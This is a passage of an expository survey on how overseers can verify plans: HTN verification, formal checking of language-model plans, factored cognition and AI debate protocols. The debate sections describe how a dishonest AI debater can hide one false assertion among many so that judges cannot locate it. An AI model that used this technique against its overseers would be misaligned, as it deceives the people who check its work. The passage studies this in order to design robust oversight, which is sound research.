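- **Ordering constraints** say which subtasks must come before which others. They can fix the whole sequence (a total order) or leave some subtasks free to happen in either order (a partial order).

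To verify a plan, a program has to check that the actions can run in the given order and that the plan is derivable. A plan is derivable if someone could get it from the initial task by applying methods until only actions are left, without breaking any ordering constraint.

Suppose the clinic's model has one method for "move the appointments", which is to freeze bookings, export, import and check, in that order.

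| Plan | Runs and reaches the goal? | Derivable? |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze, export, import, check | Yes | Yes |
| Export, import, check | Yes | No, the freeze is missing |
| Export, freeze, import, check | Yes | No, the freeze comes too late |
| Freeze, import, export, check | No | No |

The second and third plans pass the simulation but would lose Saturday's patient. The method rules them out even though the model contains nothing about patients or weekends.

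The test also rejects good plans that nobody has written a method for. Moving one doctor's appointments at a time might work well, but the clinic can't derive that plan from its only method. Even a plan that first backs up the old system fails. Some planning researchers therefore allow task insertion, where a plan may contain extra actions as long as it has the required ones in the right order. The plan with the backup then passes, but if the model has an action that reopens bookings, so does "freeze, reopen, export, import, check", which defeats the purpose of the freeze.

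### Why derivability is hard to check

Simulation takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that HTN verification is NP-complete. A program can quickly confirm the right derivation if given one, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Verification remains NP-complete even if the actions have no preconditions or effects, the methods impose no order, and the breakdown is only two levels deep.

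The proof turns a known hard problem into a verification problem. The hard problem is to pick k nodes in a network so that every link has a picked node at one or both ends. Each link becomes a compound task with two methods, one for each end, and each method produces an action named after the node at that end. The plan contains a limited number of copies of each node's action, and further tasks use up all the copies for all but k of the nodes. The plan is therefore derivable exactly when the remaining k nodes can be chosen so that they touch every link.

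In that proof, the difficulty comes from choosing the right methods. Lin and Bercher (2023) showed in *Was Fixing This Really That Hard?* that matching the tasks in a breakdown to the steps of a plan is NP-complete on its own. Suppose a breakdown contains two tasks called "restart the server", one required before the export and the other before the import. The plan is "restart, export, restart, import". If a verifier matches the first restart to the task required before the import, the other restart comes too late for the export and the plan looks wrong, even though the opposite match works. With ten restarts, there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible matches.

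Lin and Bercher's proof uses 3SAT, a standard logic problem in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "x or y or not z", has at least one true part. For each variable, the breakdown has two tasks with the same name, one for x and one for "not x". For each clause, it has three tasks with the same name, one for each part of the clause, and each must come after the task for that part. The plain sequence of actions in the plan is one action for every variable, then one for every clause, then the leftover actions. Matching the early action for x to one of its two tasks sets x to true or false. A clause's early action then has a match only if one of the clause's parts is true. A fast way of matching actions to tasks would therefore solve every 3SAT problem quickly.

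An overseer can avoid most of this work by asking the planner to supply its derivation with the plan. With the derivation, verification takes polynomial time, as Höller, Wichlacz and colleagues (2022) note in *Compiling HTN Plan Verification Problems into HTN Planning Problems*. The 2020 International Planning Competition required entrants to supply it for this reason. Given Lin and Bercher's result, the derivation also has to record which task each step of the plan came from. Giving the steps distinct names also solves the matching problem. If two steps are named "restart before the export" and "restart before the import", each has only one possible match.

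#### Structures that make it easier

Some ordering constraints are much easier to handle than others. Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024), in *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, worked out several cases for breakdowns that already consist of actions only. Here they are alongside cases that researchers had settled earlier:

| Ordering constraints | Difficulty of verification |
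|---|---|
| One fixed sequence | Polynomial |
| None | Polynomial, because the verifier only has to count the actions of each kind and simulate the plan |
| A fixed number of sequences, plus any number of unconstrained steps | Polynomial |
| Any number of independent sequences | NP-complete, even with two kinds of action |
| Any number of separate groups, each with one step that must come before several others | NP-complete |
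| A few steps that between them take part in every constraint | Manageable while that number of steps stays small |

For a fixed number of sequences, the verifier goes through the plan and records every possible combination of how many steps have been used so far from each sequence. Three sequences of ten steps give at most 11³ = 1,331 combinations, but ten sequences give up to about 26 billion. So, at least when the teams' steps share names, a breakdown that is easy to verify for a clinic with three teams working in parallel can become impractical to verify with ten.

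Brand and colleagues show that if the initial tasks still need breaking down, the easy cases stay easy as long as there are fixed limits on the number of compound tasks at the start, the number of subtasks in a method, and the number of levels. The verifier can then list every complete breakdown and check each one. For example, with two compound tasks at the start, two methods for each compound task, at most three subtasks in a method, and two levels, there are at most 2⁸ = 256 breakdowns.

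When every method is totally ordered, verification takes polynomial time even without these limits. Methods then work like grammar rules, which break a sentence into phrases and phrases into words, so checking a plan amounts to parsing a sentence.

All of these results are for models that list every concrete action separately. Because the full list can be enormous, modellers usually write actions with variables, such as "export the appointments of doctor X". Lauer and colleagues showed that verifying a plan directly against such a model is PSPACE-complete if every method has at least one subtask, and EXPTIME-complete if methods can be empty. EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time in the worst case. A total order doesn't make verification easier. But the worst case is a poor guide to ordinary plans, which existing verifiers handle rather well.

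### How verifiers work and how well they do

A parser works upwards from the plan's steps to the initial task. *On Total-Order HTN Plan Verification with Method Preconditions* (Lin, Behnke and colleagues, 2023) extends CYK, a standard parsing algorithm, to totally ordered plans. For each stretch of the plan, the program records which compound tasks could produce exactly that stretch, and it combines short stretches into longer ones. The plan passes if the initial task can produce all of it. The running time grows with the cube of the plan's length.

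Another approach is to write the question as a logical formula. In *Accelerating SAT-Based HTN Plan Verification by Exploiting Data Structures from HTN Planning*, Lin, Behnke and Bercher (2023) construct a formula that can be true exactly when some breakdown of at most K levels produces the plan. A program called a SAT solver then looks for a way to make the formula true. If there isn't one, the verifier raises K by one and tries again, rejecting the plan if it reaches a set limit without success. A simple limit is 2 × (steps in the plan) × (compound tasks in the model + 1). For the clinic's four steps and one compound task, this gives 16 levels, though the actual breakdown has only one.

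Höller and colleagues use an ordinary HTN planner to check a plan. They replace the plan's first action with a copy that can run only at the start, the second with a copy that can run only after the first, and so on, and block all other actions. The planner can produce only that plan, so it finds a solution exactly when the plan is valid.

The three papers tested these programs on plans from the 2020 planning competition, with ten minutes for each plan. The table gives the share of plans each program decided correctly. It shows two planners for the planner-based approach, one that searches forwards from the initial state and one that uses a SAT solver.

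| Plans | Number | CYK parser | SAT verifier | Forward-search planner | SAT-based planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totally ordered, valid | 10,961 | 99.6% | | 99.7% | 89.0% |
| Totally ordered, invalid | 1,406 | 100% | | 97.0% | 51.7% |
| Partially ordered, valid | 1,211 | | 99.6% | 92.1% | 99.2% |
| Partially ordered, invalid | 339 | | 100% | 88.5% | 18.9% |

The SAT-based planner does badly on invalid plans, which matter most to an overseer. It rejected only 64 of the 339 partially ordered ones, and those 64 contained actions that don't exist in the model, so checking the action names was enough to reject them. Rejecting a plan requires a program to rule out every possible derivation, whereas accepting it requires finding only one. Developers tune planners on problems that have solutions, which does little to improve their ability to show that no derivation exists.

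Some of the 339 invalid plans were nearly valid. To make these, Lin, Behnke and Bercher took 300 valid plans and added, deleted or swapped actions to put one error in each, then discarded the plans that were still valid. Their SAT verifier rejected all 339 invalid plans when it used a tighter limit on the number of levels, and 317 when it used the simple limit.

A rejection gives little help with repairing the plan. A simulation can show which action failed, but Höller and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no HTN verifier could show why a plan wasn't derivable. A person can see that the freeze is missing from a plan as short as the clinic's, but if a plan had hundreds of steps, the planner's developers would have to work out why it was rejected themselves.

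### Steps that a valid plan could do without

A plan can pass both checks and still contain needless steps. Removing one step at a time finds some of them but misses steps that can only be removed together. Suppose the clinic's plan unlocks a folder of patient records and later locks it again, nothing in between uses the folder, and the goal requires the folder to be locked. If the clinic removes only the locking step, the folder stays unlocked. If it removes only the unlocking step, the locking step can't run, because its precondition is an unlocked folder, but the clinic can safely remove both steps.

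A plan with 20 steps has 1,048,575 possible groups of steps to remove. Deciding whether any group can be removed from a valid plan without making it invalid is NP-complete. Fink and Yang studied this problem in 1992.

In 2010, Nakhost and Müller proposed a fast approximation called action elimination. It removes one step, then removes every later step whose preconditions no longer hold. If the remaining plan still reaches the goal, it leaves those steps out. Otherwise, it restores them. It then moves on to the next step. Removing the unlocking step also removes the locking step, so this procedure finds the pair. It needs at most one simulation for each step of the plan.

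The program can still miss larger groups of pointless steps. Suppose the plan stops the reminder service, stops online booking, and then restarts both, and the restart works only if both are off. Both services were running at the start and should be running at the end, so all three steps are pointless. But if the program removes the first step, online booking still stops and the restart can't run, so booking stays off and the goal fails. Removing the second step leaves reminders off in the same way, and removing the restart leaves both off, so the program keeps all three steps.

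Action elimination damages the plan "freeze, export, import, check". No later step and no part of the goal depends on the freeze, so the program removes it as needless. An overseer who uses such a tool should check the shortened plan against the methods. Behnke and colleagues mention this kind of clean-up as one reason people need plan verification.

### Mistakes in the model

An HTN verifier treats the methods as correct by definition. If the clinic's method left out the freeze, the verifier would accept "export, import, check" and reject the better plan that includes the freeze, because that step isn't in the method.

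This kind of mistake got a planner called SHOP disqualified from the International Planning Competition in 2000, according to Georgievski and Aiello. Its domain knowledge was badly written, which led it to produce plans that didn't solve the competition's problems. The mistake was discovered because the organisers had stated the problems independently of SHOP's methods. An overseer can get some of the same protection by having one person write the methods and another write the goal.

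Modellers can also attach preconditions and effects to the compound tasks themselves. *More than a Name?* (Bercher, Höller and colleagues, 2016) describes how this helps ensure that a method carries out its task as intended. If the stated effect of "move the appointments" is that the new system holds every current appointment, a method without the freeze should fail the test. Like the entailment test for outlines, this test depends on correct assumptions about weekend bookings.

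Another option is to test the methods on examples, as programmers test code. Lin and Bercher study the case where a modeller lists plans that should pass and plans that should fail, and a program looks for changes to the methods that would make every plan pass or fail as it should. Finding such changes is NP-complete even when the list contains only plans that should pass. Deleting actions or ordering constraints becomes easy if the modeller also supplies the breakdown of every plan and says which task each step came from. Adding missing actions, the hardest kind of repair, stays NP-complete even then, because the program still has to work out which method should get the new action.

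For the clinic, listing "export, import, check" as a plan that should fail would expose the missing freeze, but someone would already have to know about the problem to list it.

### Translating plans from ordinary language

Most plans are written in prose, so someone has to translate them before any of these programs can check them. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had language models do this. GPT-4o and GPT-5 translated plans from PlanBench, a set of planning problems described in English, into Kripke structures, which list possible states and the permitted moves between them. The models also wrote each plan's goal as a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about how facts change over time. An existing program, NuSMV, then checked each structure against its formula. For comparison, the researchers asked the models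 directly whether each plan was valid.

| Model and method | Plans left undecided | Correct among decided plans | Correct among all plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, formal check | 6.9% | 95.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5, direct verdict | 0% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o, formal check | 34.6% | 52.1% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o, direct verdict | 0% | 80.4% | 80.4% |

You can calculate the last column from the other two by counting undecided plans as wrong. Most undecided plans had errors in the model's translation that prevented NuSMV from parsing it. On this test, the formal check made both models less accurate, and GPT-5 took about three times as long.

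Ramani and colleagues still prefer the formal route because a direct verdict comes with no guarantee. But the formal check's guarantee covers only the translated plan and goal. They report that some of GPT-5's structures passed the check without fully reflecting what the original plan meant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify what agents do, likewise notes that nobody has verified whether such structures have the right meaning. The translated goal can also be too weak. Ramani and colleagues' formula requires only that the goal hold at some point, so a plan that fills the clinic's new system and then wipes it would satisfy the formula.

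Both models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. But PlanBench is a fairly easy test, because its descriptions state the preconditions and effects of the actions. The clinic's manager would just write "export the appointments", and the translator would have to supply the preconditions and effects. According to the survey, this kind of checking also becomes intractable as plans get longer and involve more facts.

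A planner can avoid part of the translation problem by writing its plan in a formal language from the start. *Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026) does this for agents that use tools such as an airline's booking functions. The plan consists of stages joined by tool calls, with conditions that decide which branch the agent takes. Before the agent calls any tool, a program called Dafny checks that every call meets the tool's preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the airline's rules. Dafny tracks what must be true at each stage, so it can check all the branches without simulating them one by one.

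In one example, the plan looks up a reservation, works out how long ago the customer made it, cancels it if that was within the last 24 hours, and otherwise refuses. The two branches cover every case, so the plan can't get stuck. But the airline also requires a check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. The plan leaves this out, so the system rejects it and reports what the planner needs to repair.

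The airline's rule is that before every cancellation, a check on the same reservation must find no flown flights. Unlike an HTN method, this rule doesn't prescribe the whole procedure. The clinic's rule could be that bookings must be frozen before every export. A plan that moves one doctor at a time could satisfy that rule even if no one had written a method for it.

He and colleagues tested the system with four language models on 207 tasks. No agent broke a rule, while the best comparison system complied in at most 93% of cases. Little of this is evidence for the plan check, because a separate monitor blocks any tool call that would break a rule, regardless of the plan. The success rates are more informative, since agents completed a share of tasks 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative, depending on the model and set of tasks. He and colleagues attribute this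 to the verified plan, which shows an agent how to continue after the monitor blocks a call.

In Soteria, if the planner can't repair every fault within a fixed number of attempts, the agent goes ahead with the best version so far, along with warnings about the rules that remain unverified. This is reasonable when a monitor can stop each bad call, but an overseer who has to approve a plan in advance should reject such a plan.

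People still have to check that the formal rules are right. In Soteria, a language model drafts them from the written policy. He and colleagues then go through the policy clause by clause to confirm that each rule about changing data has a formal counterpart, if a record of tool calls is enough to enforce it. At the clinic, this review would catch a written rule that the model had overlooked. But it would miss the rule that no booking may get lost, because the clinic never wrote that rule down.

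## Dividing the review among judges who each see one part

Without a formal model, someone has to judge a plan by reading it, and a long plan can be too much for one reader. Factored cognition is Ought's proposal to split hard thinking into small, mostly independent pieces. An overseer can apply it to review by giving each judge one part of the argument that the plan will succeed. For the clinic, one judge would decide whether completing every step would achieve the goal (the entailment question). Another would see only the export step and the technician's notes on it, and decide whether that step will work.

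In 2018, Ought described a version in which each person gets one question and about 15 minutes. They can answer it or send smaller questions to other people, who know nothing about the original task. Only questions and answers pass between people, so the record contains everything the final answer is based on, and an overseer can check any part of it.

The pieces have to be fairly independent. Suppose again that the clinic can refuse bookings only by shutting down the old system, and that the export needs that system running. The judge of the closing step and the judge of the export can each approve their own step. The judge who looks at how the steps combine might notice the clash, but is instructed to assume that every step succeeds.

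### Ought's experiment with film reviews

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested this approach on arguments about film reviews. An "expert", meaning someone who had read a whole Roger Ebert review, wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% confident was true or at least 90% confident was false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations, to form a claim tree. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. False claims also got supporting trees, so the judges had to notice flaws in the trees.

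Each judge saw one step. Some judges estimated how likely the main claim was, assuming the subclaims were true. Others estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations. At least four people judged each step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates and passed the step if it was above a chosen threshold. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%, so the step would fail a threshold of 50%. A tree passed only if all its steps passed.

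The main analysis covers 49 trees, 24 of them for true claims, and 2,722 judgements. It compares judges who saw the claim alone (depth 0), the claim with quotations (depth 1), and one step of a tree with subclaims and quotations (depth 2). Trees of depth 2 had 4.2 steps on average. For each depth, Ought picked the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims that the judges accept) while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80%. The figures for depths 0 and 1 include two further trees.

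| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

Seeing some evidence helped. With the claim alone, the judges' median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike. But the difference between depths 1 and 2 comes down to one true claim and one false one, so the experiment doesn't show that dividing the argument further improved anything. The precision of 0.91 is also shaky. It rests on 11 accepted claims, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 59% to nearly 100%, and even that interval ignores the fact that Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data. Other choices gave quite different results at depth 2:

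| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Accepting trees at random would give a precision of about 0.49.

Ought examined each mistake made with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. Nine false claims had passed, and in eight of these the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. The reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history, but the subclaims seem to be enough to support the claim if judges don't notice that this evidence is missing.

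The second expert could see this gap but couldn't point it out, because rebuttals could only be quotations and no sentence in a review lists what the review doesn't contain. The length limit on quotations caused another problem. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats". Details scattered through the review showed that they were older, but the expert could quote only 200 characters of a review that could run to about 5,000. Ought proposed letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, which should help with both problems, but it hadn't tried this yet.

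Overcomplicated steps also contributed to eight of the nine false acceptances. Dividing the argument was meant to prevent this, but judges still had to weigh fine points of wording and how the evidence related to the rebuttal.

Twelve true claims failed under the same settings. In eight, the experts had made mistakes in writing the claim or its tree. In six, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a film review might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without ever using the word, and a few short quotations don't convey the effect of the whole passage. Ought's own staff also chose all the claims to suit small trees of depth 2, so claims picked by someone else might well have done worse.

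### The arithmetic of the weakest link

Ought's rule rates a tree by its weakest step. This suits a plan in which every step is essential, but it can reject many good plans. Suppose a good step passes 90% of the time, independently of the others. A good tree of n steps then passes with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is about 64% for 4.2 steps and 12% for 20. To pass 90% of good 20-step plans, the judges would have to pass about 99.5% of good steps. Ought's recall of 0.42 implies that its good steps passed roughly 81% of the time, if they were independent and equally hard to judge.

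Let a be the probability that a good step passes and b the probability that a bad one does. A tree of n good steps passes with probability aⁿ, and one with a single bad step passes with probability b × aⁿ⁻¹. The ratio is a/b for any n, so with equal numbers of good and bad trees, precision is a/(a + b). Adding steps therefore makes the judges reject more good and bad trees, but doesn't make an accepted tree more trustworthy. Dividing a plan more finely is only worthwhile if judges get better at recognising bad steps as the steps get smaller.

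Asking several judges about each step changes a and b. The table assumes that a single judge passes 90% of good steps and 40% of bad ones, that judges make mistakes independently, and that half the trees are good and the rest have one bad step each.

| A step passes if | Good steps passed | Bad steps passed | Good 4.2-step trees passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge approves | 90% | 40% | 64% | 69% |
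| Two of three approve | 97% | 35% | 89% | 73% |
| Three of five approve | 99% | 32% | 96% | 76% |
| All three approve | 73% | 6% | 27% | 92% |

Majority voting helps keep good trees from being rejected but does little to stop bad ones from being accepted, while unanimity does the reverse. Ought's best setting at depth 2 was close to unanimity, because the 1st percentile of seven or eight estimates is practically the lowest of them. A single judge whose estimate for one step fell below the 23% threshold could therefore cause the whole tree to be rejected, which fits the high precision and low recall.

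Real judges don't make their mistakes independently. If a gap in the evidence is easy to miss, most of them will miss it, and voting then makes errors more likely. If 60% of single judges would pass a bad step, 65% of three-judge majorities would pass it. Ought's judges gave most steps an average estimate above 50%, even when the expert had deliberately written a false claim, so averaging would have let more false claims through.

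### Who can write the breakdown

The judges in the film experiment only had to check trees, and the people who built those trees had read the whole review. Ought had earlier tried having people with little context also do the dividing. From September to November 2018, it had groups work on mathematical problems by programming in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. The groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

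One player later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading it could take the whole ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Bugs were hard to hand over because finding one often required understanding both the problem and the code.

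The relay was a small, exploratory experiment, and Ought couldn't tell whether the groups struggled because of the problems, the people or the software. Still, the prime-number job illustrates how a good breakdown can exist even if people who each see a small part of the task can't find it. Anyone who can program could write the test in ten minutes, but somebody first had to understand the problem well enough to see that it needed one. In 2018, Ought gave the example of an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. By then a reader has built up concepts and habits from the earlier exercises, and it isn't clear how a series of strangers with 15 minutes each could make up for not having them.

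Checking a plan is probably easier to share among judges than dividing it into parts, because the division has to come from someone who understands the whole plan, usually the planner.

If the planner is a language model, an overseer also needs to know whether the model's answer depends on the pieces it shows. There is no point in checking sub-answers if the model would have reached the same conclusion without them. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, had a model split questions into subquestions, answer each one in a separate context, and combine the answers. They tested whether this reasoning was faithful, meaning that the final answer depended on it, for example by cutting it short or planting mistakes in it and seeing whether the answer changed. By these measures it was more faithful than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, though the answers were somewhat less accurate.

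That model is long out of date, and faithfulness doesn't make the division itself correct. Newer systems still often get the division wrong. In the 2026 proof system of Li, Yang and colleagues, Lean rejected roughly half of the proposed breakdowns. When the breakdown is in prose, a judge has to check it instead of Lean, and Ought's judges missed the gap in the argument about the banned film at this kind of step.

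### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

A planner who writes the breakdown can also choose one that hides a fault. This problem came up in research on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who won. In the recursive form, one debater splits a claim into subclaims, the debaters pick one to dispute, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to assess. The judge sees only one path through an argument that may be enormous. This works as long as the honest debater knows where the flaw is and steers the dispute towards it.

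Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that this often fails. When people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could frequently build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is much harder. A dishonest debater defending the claim that it has no prime factors can pick a number X and say that there are none below X and none above X. At least one of these statements is false. An opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number, so the honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere.

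Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge might become suspicious of that particular argument because it looks so unlike the honest one. They also give a general recipe for a debater who wants to defend a false claim, F. It uses formal logic, where "if A then F" is false only when A is true and F is false.

1. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both A and "if A then F". Together these imply F. If A is false, the first assertion is wrong, and if A is true, the second is, so exactly one of them is wrong.
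2. To defend A, the debater picks another statement B with even odds and asserts "if B then A" and "if (if B then A) then A". Together these imply A. If A is true, both are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B.
3. The debater defends "if A then F" in the same way with a third statement, and goes on splitting.

Each round doubles the number of assertions, but only one is ever false. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and a judge who checks 50 at random has about a 5% chance of finding the false one.

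An honest argument can also consist of 1,024 assertions that all have to hold, so the judge sees nearly the same thing whether the argument is honest or dishonest. Whatever gets checked turns out to be right, one debater says the whole argument can be trusted, and the other insists there is an error somewhere. For example, a software supplier might defend a plan for moving a hospital's records with a thousand claims, one for each kind of record. A technician who has seen many such moves might be sure that some appointments will go missing but be unable to say which claim is wrong. If the overseer ignores that objection, the bad plan goes through, but accepting it would mean rejecting sound plans of the same size as well.

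Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had studied. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is uncertain how well these arguments would work against a fresh and competent opponent. Two of the honest arguments had reached around 30 claims with less than half the tree worked out, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the final claims. Ought's judges fell far short of that level, and their judgments of the same step varied widely.

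The honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument is of this suspicious kind, but an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, which gives the judge nothing to check. Barnes and Christiano conclude that an overseer can trust an argument only if checking it at random would expose a fault, so the argument must be small, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

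### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to avoid this problem by requiring less of the opponent. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a human can judge.

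If exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error, so hiding the flaw earns almost no reward, and the estimator never needs to find it.

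The estimator could still lie about a true claim, and the rewards between rounds are there to prevent this. In each round, the protocol draws a set of true-or-false answers to the subclaims from the estimator's probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim above. The prover receives

rᵏ × s × (M − p),

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here k is the number of rounds left, p is the probability that the estimator gave the claim earlier, and M is 1 if the sampled answers make the claim true and 0 if they don't. The prover's verdict on p is s, which is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the last round, the human's judgement takes the place of M. An estimator that lies at the start must eventually contradict either itself or the human. Since r is below 1, rewards grow from round to round, and what the prover gains at that point outweighs its earlier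 losses.

#### Stable and fragile breakdowns

The limitation is that r equals 1/ρ, where ρ measures how fragile the breakdown is. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being changed, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. To overturn the majority, one sixth of all the studies must be flawed, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. If that quarter is chosen at random, each supporting study has a 1/4 chance of changing while the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4.

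A claim that needs all of its q subclaims has ρ = q, because flipping one of them at random is enough. Many plans have this structure. If the overseer has followed the earlier advice and removed every needless step, each remaining step is essential, so a plan with 100 steps has ρ = 100. Giving each of 100 essential jobs a backup still leaves ρ at 100, because the definition lets a job and its backup fail together.

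A prover that is right but has only a fragile breakdown will lose on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safe way to fail, and for an overseer it is, because the protocol, like the weakest-link rule, rejects good plans more often than it accepts bad ones. They suggest that a future protocol might require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep debate for those that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. For a plan, a formal model could similarly check that the import comes after the export, while the debaters argue about whether the staff will learn the new system in time.

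The proof also needs several other assumptions:

- An honest prover can correctly answer every subquestion that comes up.
- The human's judgement in the last round is right.
- Training settles into an equilibrium in which the estimator responds as well as it can to the prover's strategy.
- The overseer is content with honesty paying off on average over many questions, since the theorem promises nothing about any single one.

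The estimator is supposed to need about as much computation as the prover, but the bound contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten, so the prover has to divide each claim into just a few parts. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

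#### A limit on what clever rules can do

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that drops the estimates. The prover states an answer to each subclaim. The critic can then show that the breakdown is too fragile, in which case the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, using weights it calculates from how the subclaims combine.

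Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of 99 papers support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, the prover must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66 papers, so checking one at random would reveal an error at least a quarter of the time. If the prover says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and the critic can object to that fragility without reading any papers.

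Over d levels, the critic catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance is at least 1 in 64 per debate, whereas a full tree with 99 branches at every level has 970,299 endpoints. Repeating the debate raises the chance as high as the overseer likes. Unlike the earlier result, this one holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for either side whatever the other does.

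Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can query but not inspect. The number of judgements must grow in proportion to ρᵈ. In the logic example above, every claim needs both of its parts, so ρ is 2, and ten levels give 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the number of assertions at the bottom. If a plan has a thousand parts that all have to work and can each fail in their own way, the overseer can't expect a better-designed debate to avoid the checking. They would need to change the plan so that fewer parts are critical, or find a different kind of evidence for some of them, such as a formal proof or a trial run.

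#### Tests with language models

Debate without an estimator has had some success. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested it on code, logic and mathematics with judges weaker than the debaters. They compared it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer unopposed. Debate did better, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. A judge who is able enough may be hard to find for plans, where even capable reviewers overlook missing steps.

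Prover-estimator debate has done much worse so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models, mostly with one billion parameters, as prover and estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. Larger models checked the final claims in place of a human. Over up to 100 rounds of training, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

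A debate from the three-billion-parameter model gives some idea of why. The first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the next one had little to do with the first. The estimator put every probability near 50%, although it had access to the passage. Nothing in the training directly rewarded the prover for subclaims that supported the claim above them, so a human could correctly judge a subclaim at the bottom of the tree and learn nothing about the main claim.

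Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way such models learn, not just a lack of scale. Their experiment can't really separate the two explanations. One billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and a model that can't write a relevant subclaim can't respond to subtle incentives. The debates were also shallow, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw, so the experiment didn't test how the protocol handles obfuscated arguments.

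## How well people judge plans before they are carried out

Divided review and debate both end with someone judging a small question. When that question is whether a plan leaves something out, people tend to judge it badly. Psychologists have had evidence of this since the 1970s from studies of fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the ways something can go wrong into branches.

### Gaps that people don't notice

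In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they first published in 1978. College students looked at a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two groups got trees that lacked three of the named branches. The researchers told everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility, then asked how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would account for.

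Students who noticed what was missing should have moved its share to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who judged, and which tree | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
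| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branch | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

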